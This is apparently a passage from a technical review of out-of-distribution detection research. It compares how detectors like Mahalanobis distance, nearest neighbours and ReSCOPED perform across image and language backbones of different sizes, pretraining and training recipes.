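Kuan and Mueller provide better evidence that the gap between detectors can shrink. They trained a ResNet-50 and a Swin Transformer, a variant of the Vision Transformer, on each of several ID datasets and tested eight detectors on both networks. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, nearest neighbours scored 0.94 on the ResNet-50 and class-conditional Mahalanobis scored 0.87. On Swin, both scored 0.99, with nearest neighbours ahead by only 0.002.

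With the datasets swapped, nearest neighbours' lead over Mahalanobis fell from 0.11 to 0.04, but part of the drop is an effect of the scale. Mahalanobis put 1.5 times as many pairs of inputs in the wrong order as nearest neighbours did on the ResNet-50, and twice as many on Swin.

The poor relative Mahalanobis result on Roman numerals and digits, mentioned earlier, came from Swin and is an exception to version (a). The AUROC was 0.875, against 0.999 on the ResNet-50, even though Swin was the more accurate classifier.

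### When pretraining decides which detector works

In *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) examined 296 Vision Transformers of the same "base" size. All were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K as the last step, but their training settings and pretraining differed. Some had been trained only on ImageNet-1K, while others had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K or started from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions.

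The best detector depended on the pretraining. On NINCO, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k had false positive rates of roughly 45% to 60% with MaxLogit, which uses the classifier's highest class score before conversion to a probability. With Mahalanobis, the best of these networks had rates below 30%. Networks with CLIP pretraining did better with MaxLogit, and their rates with Mahalanobis were often above 90%. Those high rates are partly due to Mahalanobis being a poor fit for CLIP features, so testing only that detector would exaggerate the features' weakness for out-of-distribution detection.

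Fine-tuning settings also affected detection. Two of the networks Müller and Hein tested were versions of one pretrained network, publicly released by other researchers and fine-tuned at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.03. With Mahalanobis, their false positive rates on NINCO were similar, at 31.9% and 34.1% respectively. On synthetic images such as noise, which should be easy to detect, the rates were 0% and 48.1%. With MaxLogit, both versions had rates close to 0% on the synthetic images. Both also had a classification accuracy of about 84%, so the problem could not be seen from accuracy.

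These results make it hard to rank representations without specifying the detector. They support the view that pretraining matters a great deal, but they count against version (c), since the wrong detector could perform poorly even with a good backbone.

### Nearest neighbours on frozen DINOv2 features

By 2025, researchers had turned to backbones that needed no fine-tuning. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several frozen base-size Vision Transformers, with ImageNet-1K as ID. DINOv2, which was trained on a large set of unlabelled images, performed best. With a nearest-neighbour detector, its FPR@95 averaged 29.3% over four common OOD sets of plants and animals, scenes and textures.

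Zhao and colleagues describe this as comparable to NegPrompt, a more complex method that trains text prompts for CLIP, although NegPrompt did better on these sets, at 23.0%. On NINCO and ImageNet-O, two sets chosen to be difficult, DINOv2 averaged 8.9% and beat NegPrompt by about 50 points. That figure is surprisingly low, because a plain average of 8.9% means at most 17.8% on NINCO, where the best fine-tuned networks that Müller and Hein tested only just got below 30%.

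The study applied four detectors to the same features, which makes it more informative about detectors than its headline result suggests. The four included MSP, MaxLogit, and Energy, which combines all the raw class scores into one number. This table shows the average FPR@95 on the four common sets, where lower is better.

| Backbone | Energy | MSP | MaxLogit | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
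| Pretrained on ImageNet-1K only | 58.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 38.0% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 52.0% | 40.9% | 41.7% | 29.3% |

Every detector improved with DINOv2. The lead of nearest neighbours over MSP shrank from 29 points to 12, but its lead over Energy grew from 20 to 23. In these results, the choice of detector still mattered, because switching from MSP to nearest neighbours on DINOv2 added 12 points, while switching to DINOv2 added 9 for nearest neighbours.

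These comparisons all set feature-based detectors against output-based ones. Zhao and colleagues did not report Mahalanobis performance on DINOv2, so their results cannot show whether a global detector would have matched a local one.

### Language models

Research on text took a similar course. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021), Xu and colleagues built a label-free detector on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They computed a mean and covariance for every layer from ID text, which gave each new sentence one Mahalanobis distance per layer. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around ID examples, combined these distances into a single score. They used the same detector with and without further training BERT on the ID text, so only the backbone varied.

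Liu and colleagues moved to large language models in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) and varied the detector, the amount of in-distribution (ID) data and whether the model was fine-tuned. Detectors based on distances between features did better than those based on the model's output. Cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, was among the best both with and without fine-tuning. It worked even with a single example of each ID class.

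Mahalanobis broke down with one example per class because each example was then its own class mean. Every deviation from the mean was zero, so the shared covariance was also zero and could not be inverted. As with Tajwar and colleagues' smaller training sets, the ranking of detectors can depend on how many ID examples the operator has.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to how sentence vectors are spread over directions. If a model's vectors all point in nearly the same direction, the angles between them carry little information. The vectors from large language models were spread more evenly, a property called isotropy, so angles could distinguish them. On this account, a very simple detector works because the features suit it. Barkley and colleagues later made a similar argument about covariance.

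### Whether near-OOD detection needs fine-tuning

Fort and colleagues argued early on for fine-tuning. They projected a Vision Transformer's features onto two dimensions and found that pretraining alone separated the CIFAR-100 classes well but didn't give OOD images clearly higher Mahalanobis scores. After fine-tuning, each class formed a tight cluster and the OOD images stood out.

Their numerical comparison is less direct because it used a small classifier trained on the features of ID images and a few known OOD images, a setting they call few-shot outlier exposure. With one image per OOD class, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 0.89 without fine-tuning and 0.99 with it. With 100 images per class, it was 0.98 without fine-tuning and almost 1 with it. Fine-tuned features therefore needed fewer OOD examples, but these results don't measure how well a detector fitted only to ID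 data would do on the frozen features.

Müller and Hein applied class-conditional Mahalanobis to each network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the false positive rate on NINCO every time. With the smaller learning rate, the best frozen network's rate fell from 38.6% to 29.4%, and the worst's from 86.8% to 37.6%. The frozen networks also did badly on the synthetic images, with rates of 46% or more. Fine-tuning did not always help there. At the larger learning rate, it raised one network's rate from 59.2% to 75.7%.

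When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K in the ordinary way, classification accuracy rose from 81.7% to 86.0%, but OOD detection hardly changed. Average FPR@95 improved from 29.3% to 28.3%, AUROC worsened from 0.927 to 0.922, and three of the four OOD sets became harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reduces the model's ability to generalise.

Their own method is a more elaborate kind of fine-tuning. It divides the ImageNet classes into groups and trains a separate copy of the network's last block for each group, blending training images in proportions that depend on how well the model already recognises the class. This lowered the average FPR@95 to 17.0%. The detector was nearest neighbours throughout, so the improvement came from the features. Frozen DINOv2 was a strong starting point, but the same backbone could produce a better representation.

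For text, *Is Fine-tuning Needed? Pre-trained Language Models Are Near Perfect for Out-of-Domain Detection* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) argued that fine-tuning is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues had earlier treated it as an optional way to raise accuracy. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) then argued for using models that had already been fine-tuned. These positions are compatible, because if a frozen model is almost perfect on one kind of shift, fine-tuning can add little there but may still help on a harder one.

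Up to 2025, the evidence favoured fine-tuning for near-OOD images with backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but it was mixed for DINOv2. The studies used different backbones, detectors and test data, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. In 2026, Barkley and colleagues reopened the question by arguing for frozen features with larger models.

### Few tests of model size alone

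A good test of whether the detector gap shrinks as backbones grow would use several sizes of the same backbone, all pretrained the same way, and run at least one global and one local detector on each. None of these image studies did this. Kuan and Mueller used both kinds of detector, but their two backbones differ in architecture, and ResNet-50 produces vectors twice as long as Swin's. Müller and Hein and Zhao and colleagues varied the pretraining but kept the size the same. Fort and colleagues' two BiT networks differ in size, but two networks are too few to establish a trend, and neither MSP nor Mahalanobis is a local detector.

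*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy et al., 2021), a study of text, came closest. It tested MSP and Mahalanobis on base, large and distilled versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. A distilled model is trained to imitate a larger one, so it differs from the other versions in training as well as size. That leaves only two sizes to compare in each family, and the study again included no local detector. When a newer backbone did better in these benchmarks, the reason could have been its size, architecture or pretraining.

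## A direct test of the claim across model sizes

Barkley and colleagues applied one global and one local detector to the same frozen features from three sizes of one image backbone and three sizes of one language model. Earlier image studies lacked this comparison. The gap between the detectors almost vanished at the largest size on the hardest image tasks and on one of two text tasks. On the remaining tasks, the gap was already tiny at the smallest size, and on one of them it grew.

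They conclude that better representations improve both detectors and that the gap between them becomes negligible as backbones grow, which are versions (a) and (b) of the claim. They say that scale reduces the importance of detector choice, but they do not assert version (c).

### Backbones, tasks and detectors

The main image backbone is DINOv3, in its Small, Base and Large versions. Three other backbones, all of Base size, allow comparisons at a fixed size: DINOv2, the original DINO (DINOv1 from here on) and a Vision Transformer pretrained with class labels. The language models are BERT and the versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

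The global detector is label-free Mahalanobis distance, and the local one is ReSCOPED, the diffusion-based detector described earlier. Each detector's settings are the same on every task.

Nine of the image tasks use small pictures. CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA each serve as the ID set, with the other two and CIFAR-100 as OOD sets. All these pictures are shrunk to 32×32 pixels and then enlarged, because otherwise a detector could identify OOD images by their resolution. The DINOv3 models are also tested on two harder tasks, with ImageNet-200 as ID and SSB-hard or NINCO as OOD. The text tasks are CLINC150 and SST. Barkley and colleagues count 59 backbone-task pairings, 51 on images and 8 on text, although their tables list nine more.

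Moving the local detector from pixels to features greatly improved AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD. SCOPED, which works directly on images, scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, while ReSCOPED reached 0.864 on DINOv3 Small and 0.969 on DINOv3 Large. The two versions also differ in details such as the noise level, but the improvement is far larger than such details would usually produce. With SVHN as the OOD set, however, SCOPED scored 0.814 on pixels, while ReSCOPED scored only 0.683 on DINOv1 and 0.698 on DINOv2.

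### Where the gap closed

These are the AUROCs on the harder image tasks and on text.

| ID data | Backbone | Label-free Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Detector gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 (average of two OOD sets) | DINOv3 Small | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| | DINOv3 Base | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| | DINOv3 Large | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| SST | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.939 | 0.764 | 0.175 |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.934 | 0.876 | 0.058 |
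| | Qwen3 4B | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.002 |
| CLINC150 | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.000 |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.006 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.003 |

The ImageNet-200 results are the best evidence for version (b), because both detectors' AUROCs stay well below 1. On DINOv3 Small, ReSCOPED put 38.6% of pairs in the wrong order and Mahalanobis 29.3%, so ReSCOPED made about a third more errors. If that ratio had held on DINOv3 Large, where Mahalanobis got 11.3% of pairs wrong, ReSCOPED would have got 14.9% wrong, an AUROC gap of 0.036. It actually got 11.8% wrong, so the detectors converged by much more than the upper limit on AUROC can explain.

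Faulty test images probably don't explain the shrinking gap either. The ImageNet objects in SSB-hard could limit both detectors to similar scores, but the gap also fell on the cleaner NINCO, from 0.088 to 0.038 to 0.002.

However, the lead changed at each step, from Mahalanobis on Small to ReSCOPED on Base and back to Mahalanobis on Large. The two detectors may differ by a random amount that shrinks as the backbone grows, or their curves may cross and Large may happen to lie near a crossing. Mahalanobis gained 0.090 at each step, whereas ReSCOPED gained 0.220 and then 0.048, so the gap could widen again at the next size. Three sizes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

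On SST, the gap closed because ReSCOPED caught up with Mahalanobis, whose performance barely changed. Mahalanobis had its best AUROC, 0.965, on the much smaller and older BERT, compared with 0.951 on the largest Qwen3. For this detector and task, a bigger and newer backbone was no improvement, which counts against version (a).

The CLINC150 results fit version (a) better. Replacing BERT with the largest Qwen3 raised Mahalanobis from 0.791 to 0.903 and ReSCOPED from 0.815 to 0.900. Switching from Mahalanobis to ReSCOPED on BERT added only 0.024, so the backbone mattered several times as much as the detector. But the results don't support the idea that the gap between detectors shrinks with model size, because the smallest Qwen3 already had no gap. BERT had one, but it differs from Qwen3 in architecture and training data as well as size.

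### Tasks with no gap left to close

The average gap across the nine small-picture tasks was 0.001 on DINOv3 Small, 0.004 on Base and 0.002 on Large. These small gaps are weaker support for the claim than they appear, because most of the tasks are too easy to test it. On the six tasks with SVHN or CelebA as the ID set, both detectors scored at least 0.993 on all six image backbones, including DINOv1, so the gap could not exceed 0.007.

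That leaves the three tasks with CIFAR-10 as ID. CelebA is also easy to tell apart from CIFAR-10, so only two of them are very informative.

| Backbone | SVHN as OOD: Mahalanobis | SVHN as OOD: ReSCOPED | CIFAR-100 as OOD: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 as OOD: ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DINOv3 Base | 0.990 | 0.968 | 0.923 | 0.919 |
| DINOv3 Large | 0.983 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.969 |
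| DINOv2 Base | 0.829 | 0.698 | 0.952 | 0.894 |
| DINOv1 Base | 0.761 | 0.683 | 0.895 | 0.819 |
| Vision Transformer Base, trained with labels | 0.942 | 0.885 | 0.869 | 0.759 |

With SVHN as OOD, both detectors did worse on DINOv3 Large than on Small. The share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.3% to 1.7% for Mahalanobis and from 0.6% to 3.1% for ReSCOPED, and the AUROC gap between the detectors grew from 0.003 to 0.014. Errors therefore rose more than fivefold on a far-OOD task as the backbone grew, which is the opposite of what versions (a) and (b) predict. The AUROCs are still high, so an operator might not mind the increase.

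The results with CIFAR-100 as OOD show that a small gap does not require a good representation. On DINOv3 Small, both detectors scored 0.864, so the gap was zero. Both scored higher on DINOv2 Base, which makes it the better representation if quality means how well detectors do, but its gap was 0.058.

### Size, training data and generation

Barkley and colleagues also compare DINOv1, DINOv2 and DINOv3 at Base size and treat the later generations as having better representations. Averaged over the nine small-picture tasks, the gap rose slightly from 0.019 for DINOv1 to 0.023 for DINOv2, then fell to 0.004 for DINOv3. On SVHN alone, it rose from 0.078 to 0.131, then fell to 0.022.

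All three backbones have the Base design, so their size cannot explain the drop at DINOv3, but the training data may. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) lists the training sets as LVD-142M for DINOv2 and LVD-1689M for DINOv3, an increase from 142 million to 1,689 million images, or about twelvefold. The comparison shows that a gap can close without a larger backbone. Because the training method also changed, it cannot separate the effect of more data from that of the new method.

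The Vision Transformer trained with labels seems to have the largest average gap partly because of a mistake in the published table. Barkley and colleagues give its Mahalanobis average as 0.989, but the nine scores they list average 0.978. Using the correct average reduces the gap from 0.031 to 0.020, about the same as for DINOv1 and DINOv2. DINOv3 is thus the exception among the Base-size backbones. The near-zero gaps on small pictures may be a property of that family rather than of good backbones in general.

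### Frozen features beside fine-tuned models

Barkley and colleagues tested the earlier argument that near-OOD detection needs fine-tuning, using CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. ReSCOPED on frozen DINOv3 Large reached 94.3%, which they describe as closely matching the results of fine-tuned models.

The two fine-tuned Vision Transformers that Fort and colleagues tested scored 95.5% and 96.2%. The frozen model, despite its larger backbone, put 5.7% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.5% and 3.8% for the fine-tuned models, or between a quarter and a half more errors. With the two datasets swapped, the best frozen result was 97.0%, while the fine-tuned models scored 98.4% and 98.5%, with about half as many errors.

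The frozen model is still a good option because it needs neither labels nor a separate copy for each task. Pretraining can also matter more than fine-tuning. When Fort and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv1 on CIFAR-100, class-conditional Mahalanobis reached 88.8%, well below the score for frozen DINOv3 Large.

The 94.3% has no Mahalanobis figure beside it, so it bears on the need for fine-tuning and not on the detector gap.

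On text, which model does better depends on the task. On CLINC150, the best fine-tuned BERT system scored 0.821, and frozen Qwen3 4B easily beat it with either detector. On SST, the same BERT system scored 0.981, while Qwen3 4B stayed at about 0.95.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a much larger model, DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters. They trained only a linear classifier on top of the frozen network and compared it with networks fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. For each network, they took the best of 21 detectors on each of 14 existing OOD sets. With ID as the positive class, FPR@95 averaged 27.8% for DINOv3-7B and 21.2% for EVA02-L, a fine-tuned Vision Transformer with 305 million parameters. The two were close on NINCO (18.1% and 16.9%) but far apart on SSB-hard (51.4% and 33.1%). Being 22 times larger did not make up for the frozen backbone's lack of fine-tuning, although the two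 networks also differ in their pretraining.

### A shared range of noise levels

Unlike Mahalanobis, ReSCOPED has an adjustable noise level, which Barkley and colleagues varied across all 59 pairings. They rescaled the AUROCs to combine easy and hard tasks in one curve, then averaged the middle half of the values at each noise level.

The curves for images and text both have a broad peak centred near step 5 of the noise schedule. Less noise leaves ReSCOPED sensitive to fine variation unrelated to the shift, while more noise removes the structure that separates ID from OOD inputs. Barkley and colleagues suggest that pretrained transformers expose OOD information at a common level of detail, but they do not claim that this holds beyond the models and datasets they tested.

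The plateau is useful because an operator with no OOD examples cannot tune the noise level. It also makes the comparison with Mahalanobis fairer, since ReSCOPED's results do not depend on a separate setting for each task.

The best noise levels may be similar across backbones partly because ReSCOPED normalises the features with statistics from the ID training data before it adds noise, which makes a given noise level a similar fraction of the features' overall spread on every backbone. The averaged curve can also obscure backbones that peak elsewhere, because the middle half leaves out the extremes. The sweep involves only one detector, so it is not evidence that different detectors converge.

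### How precise the figures are

The AUROC tables have no error bars. The only confidence intervals are around the noise curves, and they describe variation between pairings, not between repeated runs of one pairing. ReSCOPED would give slightly different results on a second run because its training and curvature estimate both involve random numbers.

The CLINC150 test set has 1,000 OOD requests, so an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.007. The Qwen3 gaps on CLINC150 are all smaller than that. Some of the sampling error cancels because both detectors score the same requests, but these gaps are still too small to show which detector is better. The gaps of 0.093 on ImageNet-200 and 0.175 on SST are far too large to be sampling error.

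Repeated runs are practical with frozen backbones. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* trained several kinds of classifier on frozen DINOv3 features at four backbone sizes, with ten random seeds each. But it tested OOD detection only at the Huge size, so its results cannot show how a gap changes as the backbone grows.

The range of detectors is also narrow. Barkley and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other detector families or harder shifts. They leave out nearest neighbours, the most common local detector, and every detector that uses a classifier's output. If ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis agree on DINOv3 Large, version (b) is more plausible for these two, but another detector could still be much better or worse than both.

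### Larger backbones and more detectors

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on the larger DINOv3 models. The closest later evidence comes from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who built a very difficult near-OOD set from 655 mislabeled images in the ImageNet-1K validation set. Annotators found that each image shows something outside the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but is labeled as an electric ray. Because the ID and OOD images come from the same dataset, a detector cannot rely on differences in photographic style.

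Two of the eight networks in the study, DINOv2-g (1.1 billion parameters) and DINOv3-7B, are frozen. The table gives each detector's FPR@95, again with ID as the positive class, followed by its AUROC. Mahalanobis++ is Müller and Hein's variant, which scales every feature vector to length 1 before fitting.

| Detector | DINOv2-g | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 69.9%, 0.744 | 93.0%, 0.708 |
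| Mahalanobis++ | 70.1%, 0.741 | 74.8%, 0.763 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 69.3%, 0.754 | 70.2%, 0.800 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 69.5%, 0.754 | 64.4%, 0.806 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0%, 0.672 | 84.0%, 0.737 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.1%, 0.757 | 80.2%, 0.753 |

The best and worst of the four Mahalanobis detectors differed by only 0.8 points on DINOv2-g, but by 28.6 points on DINOv3-7B. On DINOv3-7B, plain Mahalanobis accepted 93.0% of the OOD images, close to the 95% that random scoring would accept. Rozumnyi and colleagues put the 95% margin of error for 655 images below 3.9 points, so sampling error does not explain the 28.6-point difference.

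These results are strong evidence against version (c). An operator who chose plain Mahalanobis for DINOv3-7B, believing that the detector hardly matters with such a large backbone, would have had a nearly useless monitor at this threshold. Scaling the vectors to length 1 would have recovered much of the lost performance.

The evidence for version (b) is less clear. The gap between plain Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours grew from 6 points to 9 in accepted OOD images but fell from 0.072 to 0.029 in AUROC, and which of the two did better also switched. The two backbones differ in generation as well as size. The Mahalanobis detectors here use class labels, so label-free Mahalanobis might not have failed in the same way.

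Two other studies from 2026 found that detector choice still mattered on frozen or modern backbones. *MaRS* (2026) introduces a detector based on Mahalanobis distance and tests it on chest X-rays and skin photographs, using DINOv3 and supervised Vision Transformers. The detector beat Mahalanobis++ in almost every configuration. The backbones were only Small and Base size, and Barkley and colleagues also saw gaps between detectors at those sizes on their harder tasks, so the results are compatible.

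*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on frozen models that match images with text. Replacing one model with another changed the best detector in 7 of 13 settings. The best detector could be identified with more than 95% certainty in 33 of the 39 combinations of model and setting, so close ties do not explain most of these changes. These detectors rely on the names of the ID classes, so they belong to a different family from the two that Barkley and colleagues compared.

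### Equal AUROC with different errors

Two detectors with exactly the same AUROC are not necessarily interchangeable, because they can make errors on different inputs. The table shows two detectors' scores on ten invented inputs, five ID and five OOD.

| Input | Detector A | Detector B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID 1 | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| ID 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| ID 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ID 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
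| ID 5 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| OOD 1 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| OOD 2 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| OOD 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| OOD 4 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| OOD 5 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

Both detectors produce the ten scores from the earlier AUROC example but assign them to different inputs within each group. Both therefore have an AUROC of 0.84 and the same FPR@95 under either convention. The detector gap is zero on every metric that depends only on the two sets of scores.

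If the operator flags every score of 6 or more, detector A raises a false alarm on ID 5 and misses OOD 1, while detector B raises a false alarm on ID 1 and misses OOD 5. Each makes two errors, but they have none in common, so they disagree on four of the ten inputs. If OOD 1 is the dangerous input, only detector B catches it. Averaging the two scores separates the groups perfectly, with every ID input at 4.5 or below and every OOD input at 7 or above. Averaging would not have helped if both detectors had made the same errors.

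The published results for CLINC150 suggest that this happens in practice. On the smallest Qwen3, ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis both had an AUROC of 0.856, but Mahalanobis had the higher detection accuracy (0.859 against 0.825). ReSCOPED had the larger area under the precision–recall curve for OOD inputs (0.643 against 0.617), which is higher when the top of a detector's ranking contains mostly OOD inputs. The two detectors must have ranked the requests differently, because identical rankings would have produced identical values.

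Both detectors had a detection accuracy of 0.872 on the largest Qwen3. If each misjudges 12.8% of the requests, they could disagree on anywhere from none to 25.6% of them, and the summary figures don't determine where in that range they fall.

Research on combining detectors also suggests that their errors differ. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) plots pairs of scores for ImageNet-200 and a set of textures. The two groups are easier to separate using both scores than either one alone, although the plotted detectors were picked for being uncorrelated. De la Jara and colleagues combined each detector with two further scores and rejected an input if any of the three was unusually low for ID data. For one common detector, the average share of OOD images accepted fell from 42.6% to 30.5%, so the added scores must have contained information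 that the first did not.

One source of such differences is the classifier's own mistakes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 models, measured how well detectors separate OOD inputs from ID inputs that the classifier gets right, and from those it gets wrong. Detectors that did well on one comparison generally did well on the other, but one had an AUROC of 0.907 with the correctly classified inputs and a much lower one with the misclassified inputs. Its false alarms must fall disproportionately on misclassified inputs, while those of another detector with the same overall AUROC may be distributed quite differently.

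Individual verdicts can change even when the operator keeps the same detector. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, asked what would happen if the operator had collected a different sample of ID data. They studied a detector based on distance to the nearest class mean. If σ is the spread of that class in the direction of the input, and n is the number of ID examples in the class, the score varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about

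σ / √n

With σ = 2 and n = 400, this is 0.1. An input whose score is 0.1 from the threshold has about a 16% chance of being classified differently by a detector fitted to another sample. At a distance of 0.3, the chance is about one in 700. Lee and Kang measured this variation on four image collections by refitting the detector 200 times, and the full formula, which adds a term for the overall mean, accounted for 82% to 97% of it.

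The two detectors fitted to different samples could have nearly the same AUROC, since the verdicts that change are near the threshold and can change in either direction. Classifiers have a similar problem, called predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give different answers for the same input. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) found that auditing a group of such models left far fewer incorrect predictions unchecked than auditing a single model.

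Measuring how often ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis agree would require only their scores for each input, with no new training. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues asked researchers to publish results for individual inputs and for each OOD class. The individual scores for DINOv3 Large would show whether the two detectors, which differ by 0.005 on ImageNet-200, catch the same images or miss different ones at nearly the same rate.

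## Experiments that change the training recipe or the domain and hold the model fixed

Barkley and colleagues compared backbones of different sizes and generations. Three other experiments changed the training recipe, the type of classifier or the subject of the images. In all three, the best detector in one setting was often a poor choice in another.

Evidence that the representation matters doesn't show that the detector is irrelevant. An invented example, with the AUROCs of two detectors on two networks, illustrates why.

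| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Network 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Which detector works better depends entirely on the network. Both detectors average 0.80, but on network 1, detector B scores 0.20 lower than detector A. The detectors would be interchangeable only if the two numbers in each row were about equal.

### One network design trained 56 ways

*One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates the effect of the training recipe by comparing 56 ResNet-50s trained on the same ID dataset, ImageNet-1K. Some recipes use adversarial training, on images altered to fool the network, or contrastive training, in which the network learns to produce similar features for related images. Others modify the training images or combine many techniques over a long schedule to raise accuracy.

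The researchers tested 21 detectors on every network. Their eight OOD sets include SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD data; photographs of plants, animals and textures as far-OOD data; and two "extreme" sets, one of handwritten digits and one of small pictures of clothing. They also used synthetic images. For detectors with adjustable settings, they searched for the best settings on validation data that included OOD images. So if a detector does badly on an unusual network, it is unlikely to be because its settings were chosen for an ordinary one.

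These networks are classifiers trained on labelled ID data, unlike the frozen DINOv3 and Qwen3 models that Barkley and colleagues used. Results from these classifiers are therefore only indirect evidence about large pretrained backbones.

### Accuracy as a predictor of detection

Across the 56 networks, higher accuracy on ID data did not consistently go with better OOD detection, although several earlier studies had found that it did. An operator who has no OOD examples therefore cannot rely on ID accuracy to judge a representation. The table lists some of these networks, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets.

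| Training recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 54.6% | 0.71 |
| SupCon (contrastive, with labels) | 77.4% | 0.79 |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images) | 77.6% | 0.84 |
| AugMix (blends altered copies of one image) | 77.6% | 0.90 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6% | 0.80 |
| timm A2 (a combined recipe) | 79.9% | 0.87 |
| TorchVision 2 (a combined recipe) | 80.9% | 0.74 |

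SupCon, MixUp and AugMix have almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs range from 0.79 to 0.90. The most accurate network, TorchVision 2, has one of the lowest AUROCs among the 56 networks.

The researchers describe the pattern as a rise followed by a fall. AUROC tends to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the plainly trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation is −0.08, and over all networks it is 0.04. The fall is too weak to predict much about any one network. The rise may not be caused by accuracy, because most of the less accurate networks had adversarial training, which also changes the features in other ways. Calibration, or how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, was also a poor predictor of AUROC.

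Part of the link with accuracy is arithmetic. If a is the share of ID inputs that the classifier gets right, then

AUROC = a × (AUROC against correctly classified inputs) + (1 − a) × (AUROC against misclassified inputs)

MSP's AUROC averages 0.907 for separating correctly classified ID images from OOD images, and 0.677 for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images. The second value is lower because the classifier tends to have low confidence on both misclassified and OOD images. Even if both values stayed the same, raising accuracy from 55% to 76% would lift MSP's overall AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85.

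Other detectors benefit less from this. Nearest neighbours averaged 0.891 against correctly classified inputs and 0.840 against misclassified ones. For GRAM, which uses correlations between features in many layers, both figures were 0.897, so accuracy itself makes no difference to its performance. A study that tested only MSP could easily overestimate how well accuracy predicts OOD detection performance in general.

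This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Many had tested few detectors or varied the architecture along with the training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found a negative correlation on large benchmarks, but it tested a narrow set of models that included none in the low-accuracy range.

### How much depends on the pairing

The researchers used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. A main effect is the average effect of one factor, so detectors have a main effect if some score higher than others on average across all networks and OOD sets. An interaction is the amount that a particular combination of factors raises or lowers AUROC beyond those average effects.

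In the invented example above, both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all the variation. If detector A had AUROCs of 0.90 on network 1 and 0.80 on network 2, and detector B had 0.80 and 0.70, the interaction would be zero because A would lead by 0.10 on both networks.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Type of OOD data (near, far, extreme or synthetic) | 34.22% |
| Network and detector together | 21.05% |
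| Network | 9.69% |
| Detector | 7.08% |
| Detector and type of OOD data together | 5.30% |
| Network and type of OOD data together | 3.39% |
| All three together | 8.66% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The type of OOD data has the largest effect, mainly because near-OOD images are much harder to detect. The pairing of network and detector has the second largest, at 21.05%, which is more than the separate effects of the network and the detector combined.

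The interaction's F-statistic, which compares it with the unexplained variation, is 8.47, so the interaction is about eight times as large as noise alone would produce. This comparison is needed because, with more than a thousand pairings, even pure noise would look like a sizeable interaction. The F-statistic for the three-way interaction is only 1.16, so most of its 8.66% is probably noise.

The detector's small main effect means that few detectors are better everywhere, not that detectors hardly matter. If detectors were interchangeable, every term involving the detector would be close to zero. Excluding the noisy three-way term, these terms add up to about 33% of the variation, and the terms involving the network add up to about 34%. By this measure, the choice of detector matters about as much as the training recipe.

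The percentages depend on the networks and detectors in the sample. Including backbones of different sizes and architectures would probably increase the network's share, and using only very similar detectors would reduce the detector's share.

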